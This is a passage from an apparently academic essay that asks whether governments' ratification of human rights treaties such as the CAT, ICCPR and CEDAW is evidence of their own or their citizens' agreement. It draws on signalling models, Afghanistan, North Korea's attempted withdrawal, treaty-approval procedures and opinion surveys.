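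Higher rates of torture among governments that ratify a treaty would not show that ratification causes torture. People who take cough medicine cough more than people who don't, because coughing is why they take it. Similarly, governments with bad records may join in response to criticism, or governments expecting unrest may join shortly before they start repressing it. Researchers call this the selection problem, and adjusting for wealth and war solves it only if nothing else distinguishes the governments that join.

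In 2010, the political scientist Daniel Hill tried to reduce the problem by comparing only countries that were similar in size, income, past treatment of their citizens and other respects. *Do Human Rights Agreements Prolong the Tenure of Autocratic Ratifiers?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff 2012) reports that he still found that ratifying the CAT or the ICCPR was associated with less respect for people's physical safety. But researchers can match countries only on characteristics they can measure, which do not include a ruler's private intentions.

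Which governments choose to join a treaty, and why, matters more to the argument from ratification than whether the treaty later changes their behaviour.

### When an opposition asks for the treaty

Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, asks why dictatorships that torture are more likely to join the CAT than dictatorships that do not. He argues that having several political parties makes a dictatorship more likely both to torture and to join.

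In a dictatorship with one party or none, few people dare to defy the regime, so it has fewer people to torture. It also has little reason to make a gesture against torture, since nobody with any power is asking for one. A dictatorship that allows other parties permits some criticism, and it tortures critics who go further than it will tolerate. But the parties have some influence and press for concessions, and joining the Convention against Torture (CAT) is a small one.

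If Vreeland is right, ratification supports the third step more than it first appears to, because part of the public asked for the treaty. It would be evidence that opposition parties wanted the treaty, but not that the government or the rest of the population agreed with them.

Hollyer and Rosendorff (2010), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, object that Vreeland's explanation leaves the opposition's motive unclear. The opposition would have little reason to use its influence to get a treaty that does not restrain the dictator, and if the treaty does restrain him, Vreeland needs to explain how. They also doubt Vreeland's statistics. The link between torture and joining is no longer statistically significant once the analysis includes opposition parties and many other factors, but its estimated size hardly falls. Torture and opposition parties occur together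 so often that the data may not be able to separate their effects.

An opposition might reasonably want a promise it can quote later, even if no court will enforce it. That would explain the motive but would not settle the statistical dispute.

### Signing as a threat

Hollyer and Rosendorff propose a darker explanation. Some autocrats sign the CAT because they intend to break it, and they want their opponents to know. The argument is easiest to follow as a game between a government and its domestic opposition:

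1. Chance determines how costly repression is for the government. The cost of each unit, *θ*, lies between 0 and 1. The government knows its own *θ*, but the opposition does not.
2. The government decides whether to sign.
3. The government chooses an amount of repression, *t*, and the opposition chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into removing it. Each unit of repression costs the government *θ* if it has not signed and *kθ* if it has, where *k* is greater than 1. Each unit of effort costs the opposition a fixed amount.
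4. The government survives with probability *t*/(*t* + *e*). Whoever wins gets the benefits of office.

Signing the Convention against Torture (CAT) is risky for a ruler who may later lose power. Parties must prosecute or extradite suspected torturers they find on their territory, so a deposed dictator has fewer safe places to live in exile. Augusto Pinochet's arrest in London is the best-known example.

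Every government wants its opponents to think it can repress them easily, because they would then put less effort into a fight they expected to lose. A government can't prove this by claiming to be ruthless, since a weak government can make the same claim. But if signing a treaty has serious enough drawbacks, only governments that can repress easily will sign. The opposition then concludes from the signature that the regime is strong, and resists less. The regime still tortures, but less than it would have without the treaty, because it faces less resistance.

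By the paper's formulas, if signing doubles the cost of repression, the 38% of governments with the lowest costs sign, and the opposition puts half as much effort into removing them as into removing the rest. If signing triples the cost, only 13% sign. If it raises the cost by less than half, every government signs, so the opposition learns nothing from a signature.

This simple version has a weakness. When signing doubles the burden of repression, the halved resistance exactly offsets this, whatever a government's *θ*, so a weak government could sign and be no worse off. Hollyer and Rosendorff describe another version, in which the ruler bears the burden only after losing office. The sorting makes more sense in that version, because a ruler who can repress easily is less likely to fall and so less likely to bear it.

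### What the tests found

If the theory is right, autocrats who later ratify should already be harsher than those who don't. In 2012 Hollyer and Rosendorff tested this with data from 113 countries, using only the years before each autocrat's country ratified. They used two indexes of government abuse and adjusted for income, growth, trade, opposition parties and the passage of time.

| Treaty the autocrat later joined | Earlier torture (CIRI index) | Earlier repression (Political Terror Scale) |
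|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention | Clearly more | Clearly more |
| CAT | More | No clear difference |
| ICCPR | Probably more | No clear difference |
| ICCPR protocol on individual complaints | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The evidence for the CAT therefore depends on the index used. Hollyer and Rosendorff also acknowledge two earlier studies that used other measures and found no difference between the records of governments that joined and those that did not. Harsh autocracies are probably not less likely to join, but it is harder to show that they are more likely to.

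The theory also implies that autocrats who join human rights treaties should stay in power longer. Hollyer and Rosendorff estimated that about 15 in 100 autocrats who had ratified none of twenty human rights instruments would lose power in their fifth year, compared with 9 in 100 of those who had ratified half of them. They also found less opposition activity after governments signed the Convention against Torture (CAT).

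Hollyer and Rosendorff accept that two other explanations for these results are possible. Tough rulers may survive longer and also happen to sign more treaties. Or joining may make losing office more dangerous, so rulers fight harder to keep it. Chad fits all three explanations. Its ruler Idriss Déby faced repeated coup attempts in the early 1990s, responded with torture and joined the CAT in 1995. He was still president when he died in 2021.

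### Doubts about the threat

Hollyer and Rosendorff model signing because it is usually the ruler's own decision. But a signature alone does not bind the state to the convention. One of their examples is Sierra Leone, where Siaka Stevens signed the CAT in 1985 and then retired in favour of a chosen successor, who stayed in power until a coup in 1992. Sierra Leone did not ratify until 2001, so neither man ruled under the treaty's obligations.

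Joining may also add less risk than the theory requires. Déby's predecessor, Hissène Habré, fled to Senegal in 1990, five years before Chad joined the CAT. Senegal was already a party, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that it had to prosecute or extradite him. A special court in Senegal sentenced him to life in prison in 2016. Senegal's ratification put Habré at risk, and Chad's staying out of the CAT during his rule did not protect him. In Pinochet's case, however, Chile's own ratification helped to remove his immunity. So ratifying adds some risk for a torturer, but probably not enough to double the risk of using repression.

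Opponents also have to notice the signature and read it as a threat, when they could just as easily read it as a concession. Hollyer and Rosendorff answer that more obvious threats are less convincing, because shooting a few protesters is easy enough for even a weak autocrat to do.

Near-universal ratification makes it harder to infer a government's motives from its decision to join. In the model's data for 1985 to 1996, 74 of 129 autocratic regimes never signed the Convention against Torture (CAT), so signing could set a regime apart. Now that the convention has 176 parties, joining hardly distinguishes a regime. By the model's logic, almost every government joins when joining has few consequences, and joining is then poor evidence of either toughness or conviction.

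### Rewards and imitation

A simpler explanation is that governments ratify to gain economic benefits. The European Union lowers tariffs for some poorer countries that have ratified 27 conventions, including the main human rights treaties. Pakistan ratified the ICCPR and the CAT in 2010 while it was seeking these lower tariffs, which it received from 2014.

Such rewards seem to be the exception. The political scientists Richard Nielsen and Beth Simmons looked for benefits after ratification, including praise and money, and in a 2012 draft reported "almost no evidence" that states could expect any. This weakens the idea that governments ratify for rewards but does not rule it out, because a government may ratify in the hope of a reward it never receives.

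Governments also copy one another. Simmons found that a government was more likely to ratify a treaty if others in its region had already done so. Some may have been persuaded by their neighbours' reasons, and others may just not have wanted to be the only one left out.

To the extent that governments ratified because their neighbours had, 176 ratifications are weaker evidence of global consent than 176 separate decisions would be. Similarly, if one person tastes a soup and calls it salty, and nineteen others repeat her without tasting it, only her opinion is evidence that the soup is salty.

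### Evidence that ratification is more sincere than this

Simmons gives the best case for a more hopeful view in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She argues that most governments ratify because they broadly agree with a treaty and expect to comply. Some stay out despite agreeing, often because of domestic institutions such as the US Senate. Others, which tend to be authoritarian, ratify insincerely. In her view they are often short-sighted, since they gain approval immediately and leave any trouble to a later leader.

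Citizens can use a ratified treaty to cause trouble for their government. The treaty can put a subject on the political agenda, lawyers can cite it in court, and campaigners can hold the government to its promise. Simmons found modest improvements in human rights, which were clearest in countries moving towards democracy, where people had both a reason to make demands and some chance of success. In stable autocracies, protest is too dangerous and judges are rarely independent.

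Changes in how abuse is reported may also have distorted the older findings. In 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss pointed out that organisations that report on abuse have gained better sources over the decades, look harder and count more acts as violations. A police beating that would have gone unrecorded in 1980 might appear in a 2005 report. Since ratifications also accumulated over those decades, countries could seem to get worse after ratifying when only the reporting had become stricter.

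Fariss built a statistical model that allows for changes over time in the standard used in annual human rights reports. He anchored the scale with records of mass killings, which researchers compile in hindsight and revise as they learn more. In the corrected estimates, treatment of citizens had improved since the early 1980s, and ratifying the Convention against Torture (CAT) was associated with better treatment rather than worse.

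David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov replied in 2018 that mass killing had become rarer for reasons unrelated to torture, and that using it to fix the scale makes torture appear to have declined too. This dispute is hard to settle because nobody has a direct count of torture. It matters most for Hathaway's finding about behaviour after ratification. It has less effect on the comparison of autocrats before they ratified, because Hollyer and Rosendorff adjusted for the passage of time.

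Later research is mixed. In 2013 Yonatan Lupu estimated governments' attitudes to treaties from the other treaties they had joined, much as one might infer legislators' politics from their votes. Comparing governments with similar attitudes, he found that CEDAW improved women's rights but found no clear effect from the CAT or the ICCPR. The same year, Courtenay Conrad and Emily Ritter found that joining the CAT reduced torture under rulers who were secure in office, but not under insecure ones. They think a treaty can encourage dissent, whereas Hollyer and Rosendorff expect it to discourage dissent. In 2019 Cosette Creamer and Simmons found that governments that took part in the CAT's reporting process tended to reduce torture. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties of all kinds and concluded that most treaties had failed to achieve their aims, apart from those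 on trade and finance.

Even the favourable results concern behaviour rather than agreement. A secure ruler who tortures less because he fears being taken to court may have the same opinion of torture as before.

### Afghanistan and the women's convention

Afghanistan signed CEDAW in 1980 under a Soviet-backed government. The country ratified the convention on 5 March 2003 without reservations, according to the Permanent Mission of Afghanistan to the United Nations' *Fourth periodic report submitted by Afghanistan under article 18 of the Convention* (2025). An assembly of delegates had chosen Hamid Karzai's transitional administration in 2002, and there was no elected parliament to debate the text. The 2004 constitution promised women and men equal rights.

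The Taliban took power on 15 August 2021, suspended the constitution, and have since closed secondary schools and universities to girls and women. LB.ua's *МКС видав чотири ордери на арешт лідерів "Талібану" через переслідування жінок* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that in May 2026 the Taliban approved rules under which the silence of a girl who has reached puberty and never married can count as consent to marriage. In April 2026 a legal review by the UN human rights office and UN Women found that 16 Taliban policies violate CEDAW, according to KabulNow's *UN legal review finds 16 Taliban policies violate international women's rights treaty* (2026). The Taliban have defended their measures as Islamic law.

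Afghanistan's 2003 ratification still stands, since a change of government does not end a state's obligations. The Taliban's justice minister said in September 2021 that the government would respect international instruments that did not conflict with sharia. This resembles the Saudi reservation, but states must make reservations when they join a treaty, so the official record still shows Afghanistan accepting the whole treaty.

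The diplomats in Geneva who now speak for Afghanistan under the convention represent the fallen republic and do not govern the country. They wrote Afghanistan's 2025 report, and they hold that the Taliban must obey the treaty but cannot withdraw from it or join new ones. The CEDAW Committee's *Concluding observations on the fourth periodic report of Afghanistan* (2025) show that the committee questioned a delegation of diplomats and former officials, then addressed its demands to the Taliban, who had not taken part.

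In September 2024 Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands invoked Article 29 of CEDAW, under which states can take disputes to the ICJ, against Afghanistan. The article applies because Afghanistan's government did not opt out of it when ratifying the treaty in 2003. The four states must first try to negotiate and then request arbitration. If the two sides cannot agree on how to organise the arbitration within six months, the four states can go to the court.

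Just Security's *For Women and Girls in Afghanistan, Now Is the Moment* reports that the dispute was still in negotiation nearly two years later, and argues that the four states should move beyond negotiation. Ahmadi and Kersten (2026), in *Two years ago, Canada and its allies moved to bring Afghanistan*, wrote in late September that it was unclear whether the states had begun arbitration. Just Security notes that Germany and the Netherlands supported talks with Taliban representatives in Brussels in June 2026 about deporting Afghans, so the lack of a recognised government does not prevent contact.

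The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals under a separate treaty, has moved faster. In July 2025 it issued warrants for the Taliban's leader, Haibatullah Akhundzada, and their chief justice, Abdul Hakim Haqqani. In September 2025 it issued two more, for the ministers of education and higher education, and made them public on 5 October 2026, according to LB.ua. The charge is persecution on grounds of gender. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) warned in November that a further decision by the court could narrow access to justice for other victims in Afghanistan.

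Afghanistan's entry among CEDAW's 189 parties records the consent given in 2003 by a transitional government that no longer exists. The Taliban never consented to the treaty and reject much of what it requires. Nobody asked Afghan women for their consent in 2003, although many have since appealed to the treaty's principles at great risk. The entry would be the same however many Afghans had supported the treaty, then or since.

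### What an autocrat's ratification is evidence of

Ratification is evidence that a government agrees with a treaty only to the extent that governments that agree are more likely to ratify than governments that don't. If 90 of every 100 governments that sincerely oppose torture join the CAT, and so do 85 of every 100 that practise it freely, we learn almost nothing about whether a government opposes torture from the fact that it joined. Some of the evidence suggests that the worst autocracies join more often than milder ones. If so, an autocracy's decision to join is slight evidence that it doesn't oppose torture.

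Even if the signalling theory is wrong, ratification doesn't show that a government believes in a treaty's moral terms. To get lower tariffs, placate an opposition party or match its neighbours, a government could ratify a text it doesn't believe in. If a dictator did ratify sincerely, that would be evidence of what he thinks, but not of what his people think. To learn that, someone would have to ask them or watch what they do when they get the chance.

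Citizens sometimes use a treaty that their government ratified insincerely. Czechoslovakia's communist government ratified both international human rights covenants in 1975 and published them in the official collection of laws the following year. In January 1977 about 240 citizens, among them the playwright Václav Havel, released a declaration called Charter 77 that quoted the covenants' rights and described how the government was breaking them. The government could not easily call this standard foreign, because it had ratified the covenants itself. The police interrogated the signatories, many lost their jobs, and Havel spent years in prison. Because they signed despite the risk, their signatures are much better evidence of belief than the government's ratification, but they were a very small group in a country of 15 million.

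## What the people of ratifying states were asked and what they believe

The third step of the argument, that a government's consent counts as its people's, is most plausible in countries with free elections. Even there, having a say in a treaty is different from agreeing with it. A Brazilian who voted in 1990 for the congress that approved the ICCPR had a small part in authorizing the covenant but may never have heard of it. Her granddaughter, born after Brazil joined in 1992, may believe that torture is always wrong and so agree with the covenant's ban on it, but nobody has ever asked her.

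### Who approves a treaty

International law leaves each country to decide who must approve a treaty before the government ratifies it.

| Who decides | Example | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers alone | India | The government can join a treaty without a vote in parliament |
| Ministers, unless parliament objects | United Kingdom since 2010 | The treaty lies before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can vote against it |
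| A majority in parliament | Most countries | Legislators vote for or against ratification |
| More than a majority | United States | Two-thirds of the senators present must agree |
| The voters | Switzerland, for some treaties | A referendum |

In *Treaties' End*, Hathaway (2008) compiled the rules for making treaties in every country that had a constitution in 2007. Most required a majority vote in the legislature, and 124 set the same threshold for treaties as for ordinary laws. Only five countries besides the United States required a supermajority: Algeria, Burundi, Iraq, Micronesia and the Philippines.

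Parliaments have gained influence over treaties since the nineteenth century. Verdier and Versteeg (2015), in *International Law in National Legal Systems*, studied 101 countries from 1815 to 2013 and found that these countries had steadily widened the range of treaties that need a legislature's approval. Governments can often avoid a vote by making a less formal agreement, but Verdier and Versteeg's *Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal* describes significant limits on such agreements in most places.

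This trend gives the third step only limited support, because autocracies also commonly require their legislatures to approve treaties, just as they commonly hold elections. Verdier and Versteeg found a correlation of only 0.06 between being a democracy and requiring legislative approval, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. A parliamentary vote is therefore evidence that the public had a say only if the public freely chose the parliament.

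Cope, Verdier and Versteeg (2021), in *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law*, traced the rules on treaties in 108 countries and found that a few Western European models had spread through colonial rule and usually survived independence. Countries mostly did not design these rules to give citizens a say, and whether a country's legislators vote on a human rights treaty may depend largely on who colonised it.

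The British procedure is the hardest to classify. For much of the twentieth century, under a convention called the Ponsonby Rule, governments showed Parliament a treaty at least 21 days before ratifying it. Parliament could discuss the treaty but had no formal power to stop ratification. Since 2010 the Commons has been able to vote to block ratification, though the government may try again, and it can ratify without a vote if nobody forces one. Cope and colleagues count this as a requirement of parliamentary approval but call it a borderline case. The United Kingdom had joined the seven most widely ratified human rights treaties by 2009, so MPs never had the formal power to block any of them.

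The American rule has the opposite problem. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and each state has two senators whatever its population, so the 34 senators from the 17 smallest states could block a treaty while representing about 7% of Americans. Hathaway traces the rule partly to the southern slaveholding states, which feared that northerners would bargain away their interests. In the 1950s, opponents of human rights treaties tried to restrict the treaty power further, partly because they feared the treaties would undermine racial segregation.

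A demanding ratification procedure can still make consent more meaningful. The Netherlands signed CEDAW in 1980 but did not ratify it until 1991. *Domestic Legal Institutions and International Law* traces the Dutch process and argues that ratification is harder for countries that need legislative approval than for those where a head of state can simply approve a treaty. If legislators spend years changing laws before they approve a treaty, they have at least had to consider what it requires.

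Referendums on human rights treaties are so rare that it is hard to find one on joining any of the seven. Switzerland came close in 1994, when it needed a criminal law against racial discrimination before it could join the convention on that subject. Opponents forced a referendum on the law, just under 55% of voters approved it, and Switzerland joined the convention two months later. This is about as strong as popular authorization for a treaty gets, even though about 45% of voters opposed the law.

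A government that skips its own country's procedure for approving treaties can usually still bind the state. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can escape a treaty on this ground only if the breach was "manifest", meaning obvious to any other state acting in good faith, and concerned a fundamental rule. Swaine shows in *International Foreign Relations Law* that this argument rarely succeeds. Nigeria argued that an agreement with Cameroon did not bind it because the Nigerian constitution had required approval by the Supreme Military Council, but the International Court of Justice disagreed. Somalia's parliament rejected an agreement with Kenya, but the court gave this little weight because the Somali prime minister had not questioned the agreement's validity in later dealings. Both disputes were about maritime boundaries, but the rule also covers human rights treaties.

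### Deciding on the voters' behalf

A defender of the third step can fairly reply that citizens elect governments to make decisions, and hardly anyone thinks each new law needs its own referendum. If an elected government may raise taxes or send soldiers to war, it can surely promise not to torture people.

This reply seems right about what binds the state. It also partly supports a claim of authorization, especially where an elected parliament debated the treaty and voted on it. That support is weaker in India, where ministers can ratify a treaty alone, and under procedures like Britain's, where parliament's silence is enough for ratification.

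The reply also depends on voters being able to reverse a government's decisions. Someone who dislikes a new tax can support a party that promises to abolish it, which is a large part of why a government may introduce taxes that many voters oppose. Some human rights treaties, including the ICCPR, do not provide for withdrawal, so voters cannot reverse ratification in the same way.

Voters are not very satisfied with the arrangement. In a 2008 poll of 19 nations by WorldPublicOpinion, an American-led network of research centres, an average of 85% agreed that the will of the people should be the basis of government authority. According to *Governments Widely Seen as Serving Big Interests, Not the People* (2008), 74% wanted the will of the people to have more influence than it did. The poll was about government in general, not treaties, and people can want more influence without wanting to vote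 on every convention. Still, it is awkward to defend the third step by appealing to representatives when most people think their representatives listen to them too little.

### A treaty older than most of its people

India's accession to the ICCPR on 10 April 1979 is a fairly good case of popular authorization. Indira Gandhi had suspended civil liberties and jailed opponents during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977. Voters then removed her, and the new government, led by Morarji Desai, joined the covenant.

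Anyone who was at least 18 on that day in 1979 is now 65 or older. By UN population projections, about 7% of Indians are that old, or roughly 100 million out of nearly 1.5 billion. The other 93% were children or not yet born.

Counting everyone who was an adult in 1979 also overstates how many people had a say. The voting age was then 21, so people who could vote in the 1977 election are now at least 70, and they make up 4% to 5% of the population. About 60% of the electorate voted, and a little over 40% of those voters chose Desai's party. If the survivors voted at the same rates as the whole electorate, about one in a hundred Indians alive today voted for the party whose government joined the covenant.

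Thomas Jefferson worried about the same problem in a 1789 letter to James Madison, in which he argued that "the earth belongs" to the living. He used French mortality tables to calculate that most adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that period, a rule under which India's accession would have lapsed in 1998.

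Madison replied that a country whose laws kept expiring would be in constant confusion, and that earlier generations leave benefits as well as burdens. He thought people tacitly accept an old law if they could repeal it and do not. Jefferson had already objected that the power to repeal a law is not the same as having it expire, because factions and bad representation can keep a law in force after most people have turned against it.

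Madison's argument is stronger for ordinary law, since nobody would want the ban on murder to lapse every 19 years. But he assumes that the living can repeal the laws they inherit, and until North Korea tried to withdraw from the ICCPR, it was unclear whether a state could.

### North Korea's attempt to leave

On 21 August 1997, the Sub-Commission on Prevention of Discrimination and Protection of Minorities, a UN human rights body, passed a resolution criticising North Korea. Two days later, North Korea's foreign minister wrote to the UN Secretary-General to say that his government was withdrawing from the ICCPR. In *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR*, Evatt calls this the first such notice since the covenant came into force in 1976.

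The United Nations' *Notification de la Republique populaire democratique de Coree* (1997) reproduces North Korea's letters. The foreign minister said that North Koreans already enjoyed rights "far higher" than the covenant required and would continue to. In October the government added that it objected only to those who had misused the covenant, not to the covenant itself. It therefore claimed to agree with the covenant while trying to withdraw its consent. Few people will believe this claim, but a government could make it sincerely, since it can think a rule is right and still refuse to let others enforce it.

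UN lawyers replied that withdrawal seemed impossible unless every other party agreed. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may leave a treaty without an exit clause, such as the ICCPR, only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The lawyers pointed out that governments had written exit clauses into the racial discrimination convention a year before the ICCPR and into the ICCPR's protocol on individual complaints. The negotiators had therefore presumably left one out of the ICCPR on purpose.

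The UN Human Rights Committee's *CCPR General Comment No. 26* (December 1997) states that the rights in the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights "belong to the people living in the territory" and stay with them even if the government changes or the state breaks up. On this view, a government that ratifies gives its people rights that no later government can take back.

North Korea resumed reporting to the Committee in late 1999 but never formally reversed its notice of withdrawal, according to 38 North's *Scrutinizing North Korea's Record on Civil and Political Rights* (2021). It nevertheless remains one of the covenant's 175 parties.

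There is a good case for barring states from leaving human rights treaties. Governments are most likely to want to leave when they are about to mistreat people, and a right that a government can end at will gives little protection. But this case rests on the value of the rights, not on anyone's continuing consent. The UN lawyers wrote that human rights treaties express "universal values from which no retreat should be allowed". If states may not leave because the values are universal, the fact that they have not left is not evidence that the values are universal.

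### Whether staying in renews consent

Four of the seven widely ratified treaties let states leave on a year's notice: the conventions on racial discrimination, torture, children and disability. No state appears to have left any of them. One could say that each new government renews consent by staying, which would answer the worry that the consent came from earlier generations.

The philosopher David Hume gave the classic objection to inferring consent from staying in 1748. A man whom sailors carried aboard asleep does not consent to the captain's authority by remaining on the ship, since his only alternative is to jump into the sea. Leaving a human rights treaty is far less drastic, but it would bring heavy criticism, and a new government usually has more pressing things to do. Staying in the treaty therefore doesn't show that the government has reconsidered it and decided in its favour.

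Deliberate acts are better evidence. In 2018 a Swiss party proposed putting the constitution above most international treaties and renegotiating or, if necessary, ending those that conflicted with it. About two-thirds of voters rejected the proposal. Many of them were probably thinking of trade deals, but the campaign was largely about human rights, so the result is a sign that Swiss voters accept commitments their parents' generation made. In 2024 India sent a delegation to defend its record before the Human Rights Committee for the first time in 27 years, which at least shows that a recent elected government still accepts the covenant as binding.

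These acts renew the state's consent and, in the Swiss case, something close to the people's, but they are rare. For most treaties in most countries, nobody has asked the present population anything, so surveys are the best evidence of what people think.

### Support for human rights in general

The largest recent survey on the subject is the *Open Society Barometer* (2023), from the Open Society Foundations, which George Soros founded to fund human rights and democracy groups. Between May and July 2023, pollsters questioned 36,344 adults in 30 countries with a combined population of 5.5 billion. On average, 72% agreed that human rights had been a "force for good" in the world. 71% agreed that "human rights reflect values that I believe in", and 9% disagreed.

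Some of the strongest support for human rights came from non-Western countries, contrary to what critics who consider human rights a Western idea might expect. PassBlue's *A Global Reality Check for Leaders of Democracies* (2023) reports that 88% of respondents in Bangladesh and Nigeria called human rights a force for good, compared with 51% in Germany and 45% in Japan. Only 34% of Japanese respondents said human rights reflected their own values.

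People had more doubts about how human rights work in practice. *Barometer in Context Strengthening the Human Rights System* (Griffiths, 2023) reports that 58% thought the UDHR was still fit for purpose. But 38% agreed that human rights "do not protect me and my family", while 36% disagreed. On average, 42% thought that Western countries used human rights to punish developing ones, and in Bangladesh 76% did.

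Bangladeshis may well hold both views, since a good standard can be applied selectively. But survey respondents tend to agree with any statement an interviewer reads them, more in some countries than in others, and that could inflate both figures. Japanese respondents are known for choosing the middle of the scale. Differences between countries are therefore less reliable than the broad finding that few people anywhere reject human rights.

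The United States has not ratified the ICESCR. In the Barometer, 41% of all respondents chose economic and social rights as the most relevant to them, and 25% chose civil and political rights. Griffiths reports that economic and social rights came first in every country except Bangladesh, which has ratified the covenant. They therefore came first in the United States too. Americans seem closer to the covenant than their government is, though people can find a right relevant without thinking it should be a legal right.

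Earlier polls found similar support. WorldPublicOpinion surveyed 25 nations for the UDHR's sixtieth anniversary, and *25-Nation Poll Finds Worldwide Support for Principles in Universal Declaration* reports that an average of seven in ten people wanted the UN to promote human rights. About four in ten respondents wanted their own government to decide human rights questions, but more wanted the UN or a regional body to decide them. In a few countries, support for some rights fell when the question mentioned a difficulty such as political instability.

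### Answers on particular rights

People asked about "human rights" can decide what the term covers. They have less room for interpretation when asked about particular rights, and the answers are much more divided.

Equality between women and men is the best-documented example. In 2008 WorldPublicOpinion asked 14,896 people in 16 nations whether it was important for "women to have full equality of rights". Large majorities in every country said that it was, according to *International Poll Finds Large Majorities in All Countries Favor Equal Rights* (2009). The Pew Research Center asked a similar question in 34 countries in 2019, and in the median country 94% said that it was important for women to have the same rights as men. But in the median country 40% also said that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. CEDAW requires equal employment opportunities even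 when jobs are scarce.

The jobs question comes from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have run in about a hundred countries since 1981. In 2020 the UN Development Programme combined its results for 75 countries, home to 81% of the world's people. More than 40% thought men had a stronger claim to scarce jobs, and about half thought men made better political leaders. The programme also reported that 28% thought a man could be justified in beating his wife. That figure includes everyone who chose anything other than "never justifiable" on a ten-point scale, and so allowed even a slight exception.

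Opinions on marriage can be compared with what governments have accepted. *The World's Muslims* (2013) reports Pew's interviews with Muslims in 39 countries and territories between 2008 and 2012. The table covers four countries with large Muslim majorities.

| | Government's present position on CEDAW's marriage article | A wife should have the right to divorce | A wife must always obey her husband |
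|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Rejects equal rights during marriage and at divorce | 62% | 88% |
| Egypt | Reservation on the article | 22% | 85% |
| Indonesia | Accepts it in full | 32% | 93% |
| Tunisia | Accepts it, subject to a general declaration about its constitution | 81% | 93% |

Egypt's reservation fits what most Egyptian Muslims told Pew. Indonesia has no reservation on marriage, yet only about a third of Indonesian Muslims thought a wife should be able to end her marriage. Bangladesh rejected a duty that most of its Muslims partly supported. What a government accepted would have been a poor guide to what people in these countries believed. Tunisia is odd in another way, because most Tunisians seem to have thought that a wife must obey her husband but may leave him.

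Public opinion on torture shows a similar gap. In 2014 Amnesty International commissioned a poll of more than 21,000 people in 21 countries. On average, 82% agreed that clear rules against torture were crucial because any use of it was immoral, but 36% agreed that torture was sometimes necessary and acceptable to gain information that might protect the public. Those figures add up to 118%, so at least 18% agreed with both statements. The Convention against Torture explicitly prohibits this exception, even in war or a public emergency.

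The pattern persists. A 2025 survey of 33 countries by the Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, found that people strongly supported free speech as a principle but were much less willing to allow statements that insulted religion or the national flag. The ICCPR guarantees genuine elections, and 86% of people in the Barometer wanted to live in a democracy, yet 33% thought that army rule was a good way to run a country.

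### How far general support amounts to assent

A defender of the argument might say that the general answers are the ones that count. People often fail to live up to principles they sincerely hold, and a man who believes in equality but would favour men for scarce jobs may not have noticed the conflict. If someone pointed it out, he might change his mind about the jobs. Campaigners have won many arguments this way, which they could not have done if people did not sincerely hold the general belief.

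But he might also change his mind about equality, or explain that by "equality" he never meant identical claims to work, much as Egypt's government did in defending its reservation. We can't tell from his first answer alone which he would do. General support is good evidence that people will accept an argument made in the language of human rights, but weaker evidence that they would accept its conclusions.

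Surveys show majority support in much of the world for the treaties' terms on torture and on women's equal right to jobs. This is better evidence of agreement than any number of ratifications. In Pew's median country, most people rejected the idea that men have a stronger claim to jobs. When WorldPublicOpinion asked in 2008 about torturing terrorists to save innocent lives, an average of 57% across 19 nations still wanted an absolute ban. But majority support is far from universal agreement. If 40% of the world's adults thought that men should come first for scarce jobs, more than two billion people would hold that view.

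### Surveys where honesty is risky

Surveys could be most useful in autocracies, where neither elections nor ratification shows much about what people think. Survey answers are also hardest to trust there. The Barometer covered China, Russia, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Open Society Foundations removed some politically sensitive questions in Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Nobody can run an independent opinion poll in North Korea.

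Researchers can use a list experiment to partly measure how far fear distorts survey answers. They randomly show one group of respondents three harmless statements and another group the same three plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on any particular one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60% of the second group must have agreed with the sensitive statement.

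In 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick published results from such experiments in China. When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party. From the list experiments, the researchers estimated support at between 50% and 70%, and they consider even this an upper limit because some people may not have trusted the method.

Fear could push answers about human rights in either direction. China's government officially endorses human rights, so agreeing with them may be the safe answer, but a respondent might suspect that a pollster asking about them is working for foreigners. Pew interviewed people in Egypt and Tunisia in late 2011, in the freer months after both countries had overthrown their rulers, so their answers were probably more candid than they would be today.

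The Barometer's sampling was also limited. Its pollsters surveyed people online, and some national samples represented mainly urban centres. In Ethiopia, most people live in rural areas and only a minority use the internet, so respondents were probably better educated than the average citizen. The 82% of Ethiopian respondents who said that human rights reflected their values may not be representative of the rural population.

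### Peoples whom no state speaks for

Ratifications and national surveys are both recorded by country, which hides peoples without a country of their own. The UN estimates that about 476 million Indigenous people, around 6% of humanity, live in some 90 countries. The Kurds, who live mainly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, are in a similar position. When these states ratified human rights treaties, they did so for everyone within their borders, including peoples who had never accepted the state's right to speak for them.

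Indigenous leaders have long tried to speak for themselves. In 1923 Deskaheh, a Cayuga chief, travelled to Geneva to ask the League of Nations to hear the Six Nations' complaint against Canada. Britain and Canada opposed him, and the League never gave him a hearing. Likewise, only states could negotiate and ratify the UN treaties. Under Article 1 of the ICCPR, all peoples have a right to self-determination, but India declared when it joined that this applied only to peoples under foreign domination, not to part of a nation.

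Indigenous representatives took part in the work on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. In 1982 the UN set up a working group of five experts on the subject and let these representatives participate whether or not they belonged to a UN-accredited organisation. The experts finished a draft in 1993. Governments then argued over it for more than a decade, mainly about self-determination and land, with Indigenous delegates present. In 2006 African governments delayed the vote, and the compromise that followed added a clause protecting the territorial integrity of states. Indigenous leaders consulted their regional groups, and most accepted the compromise.

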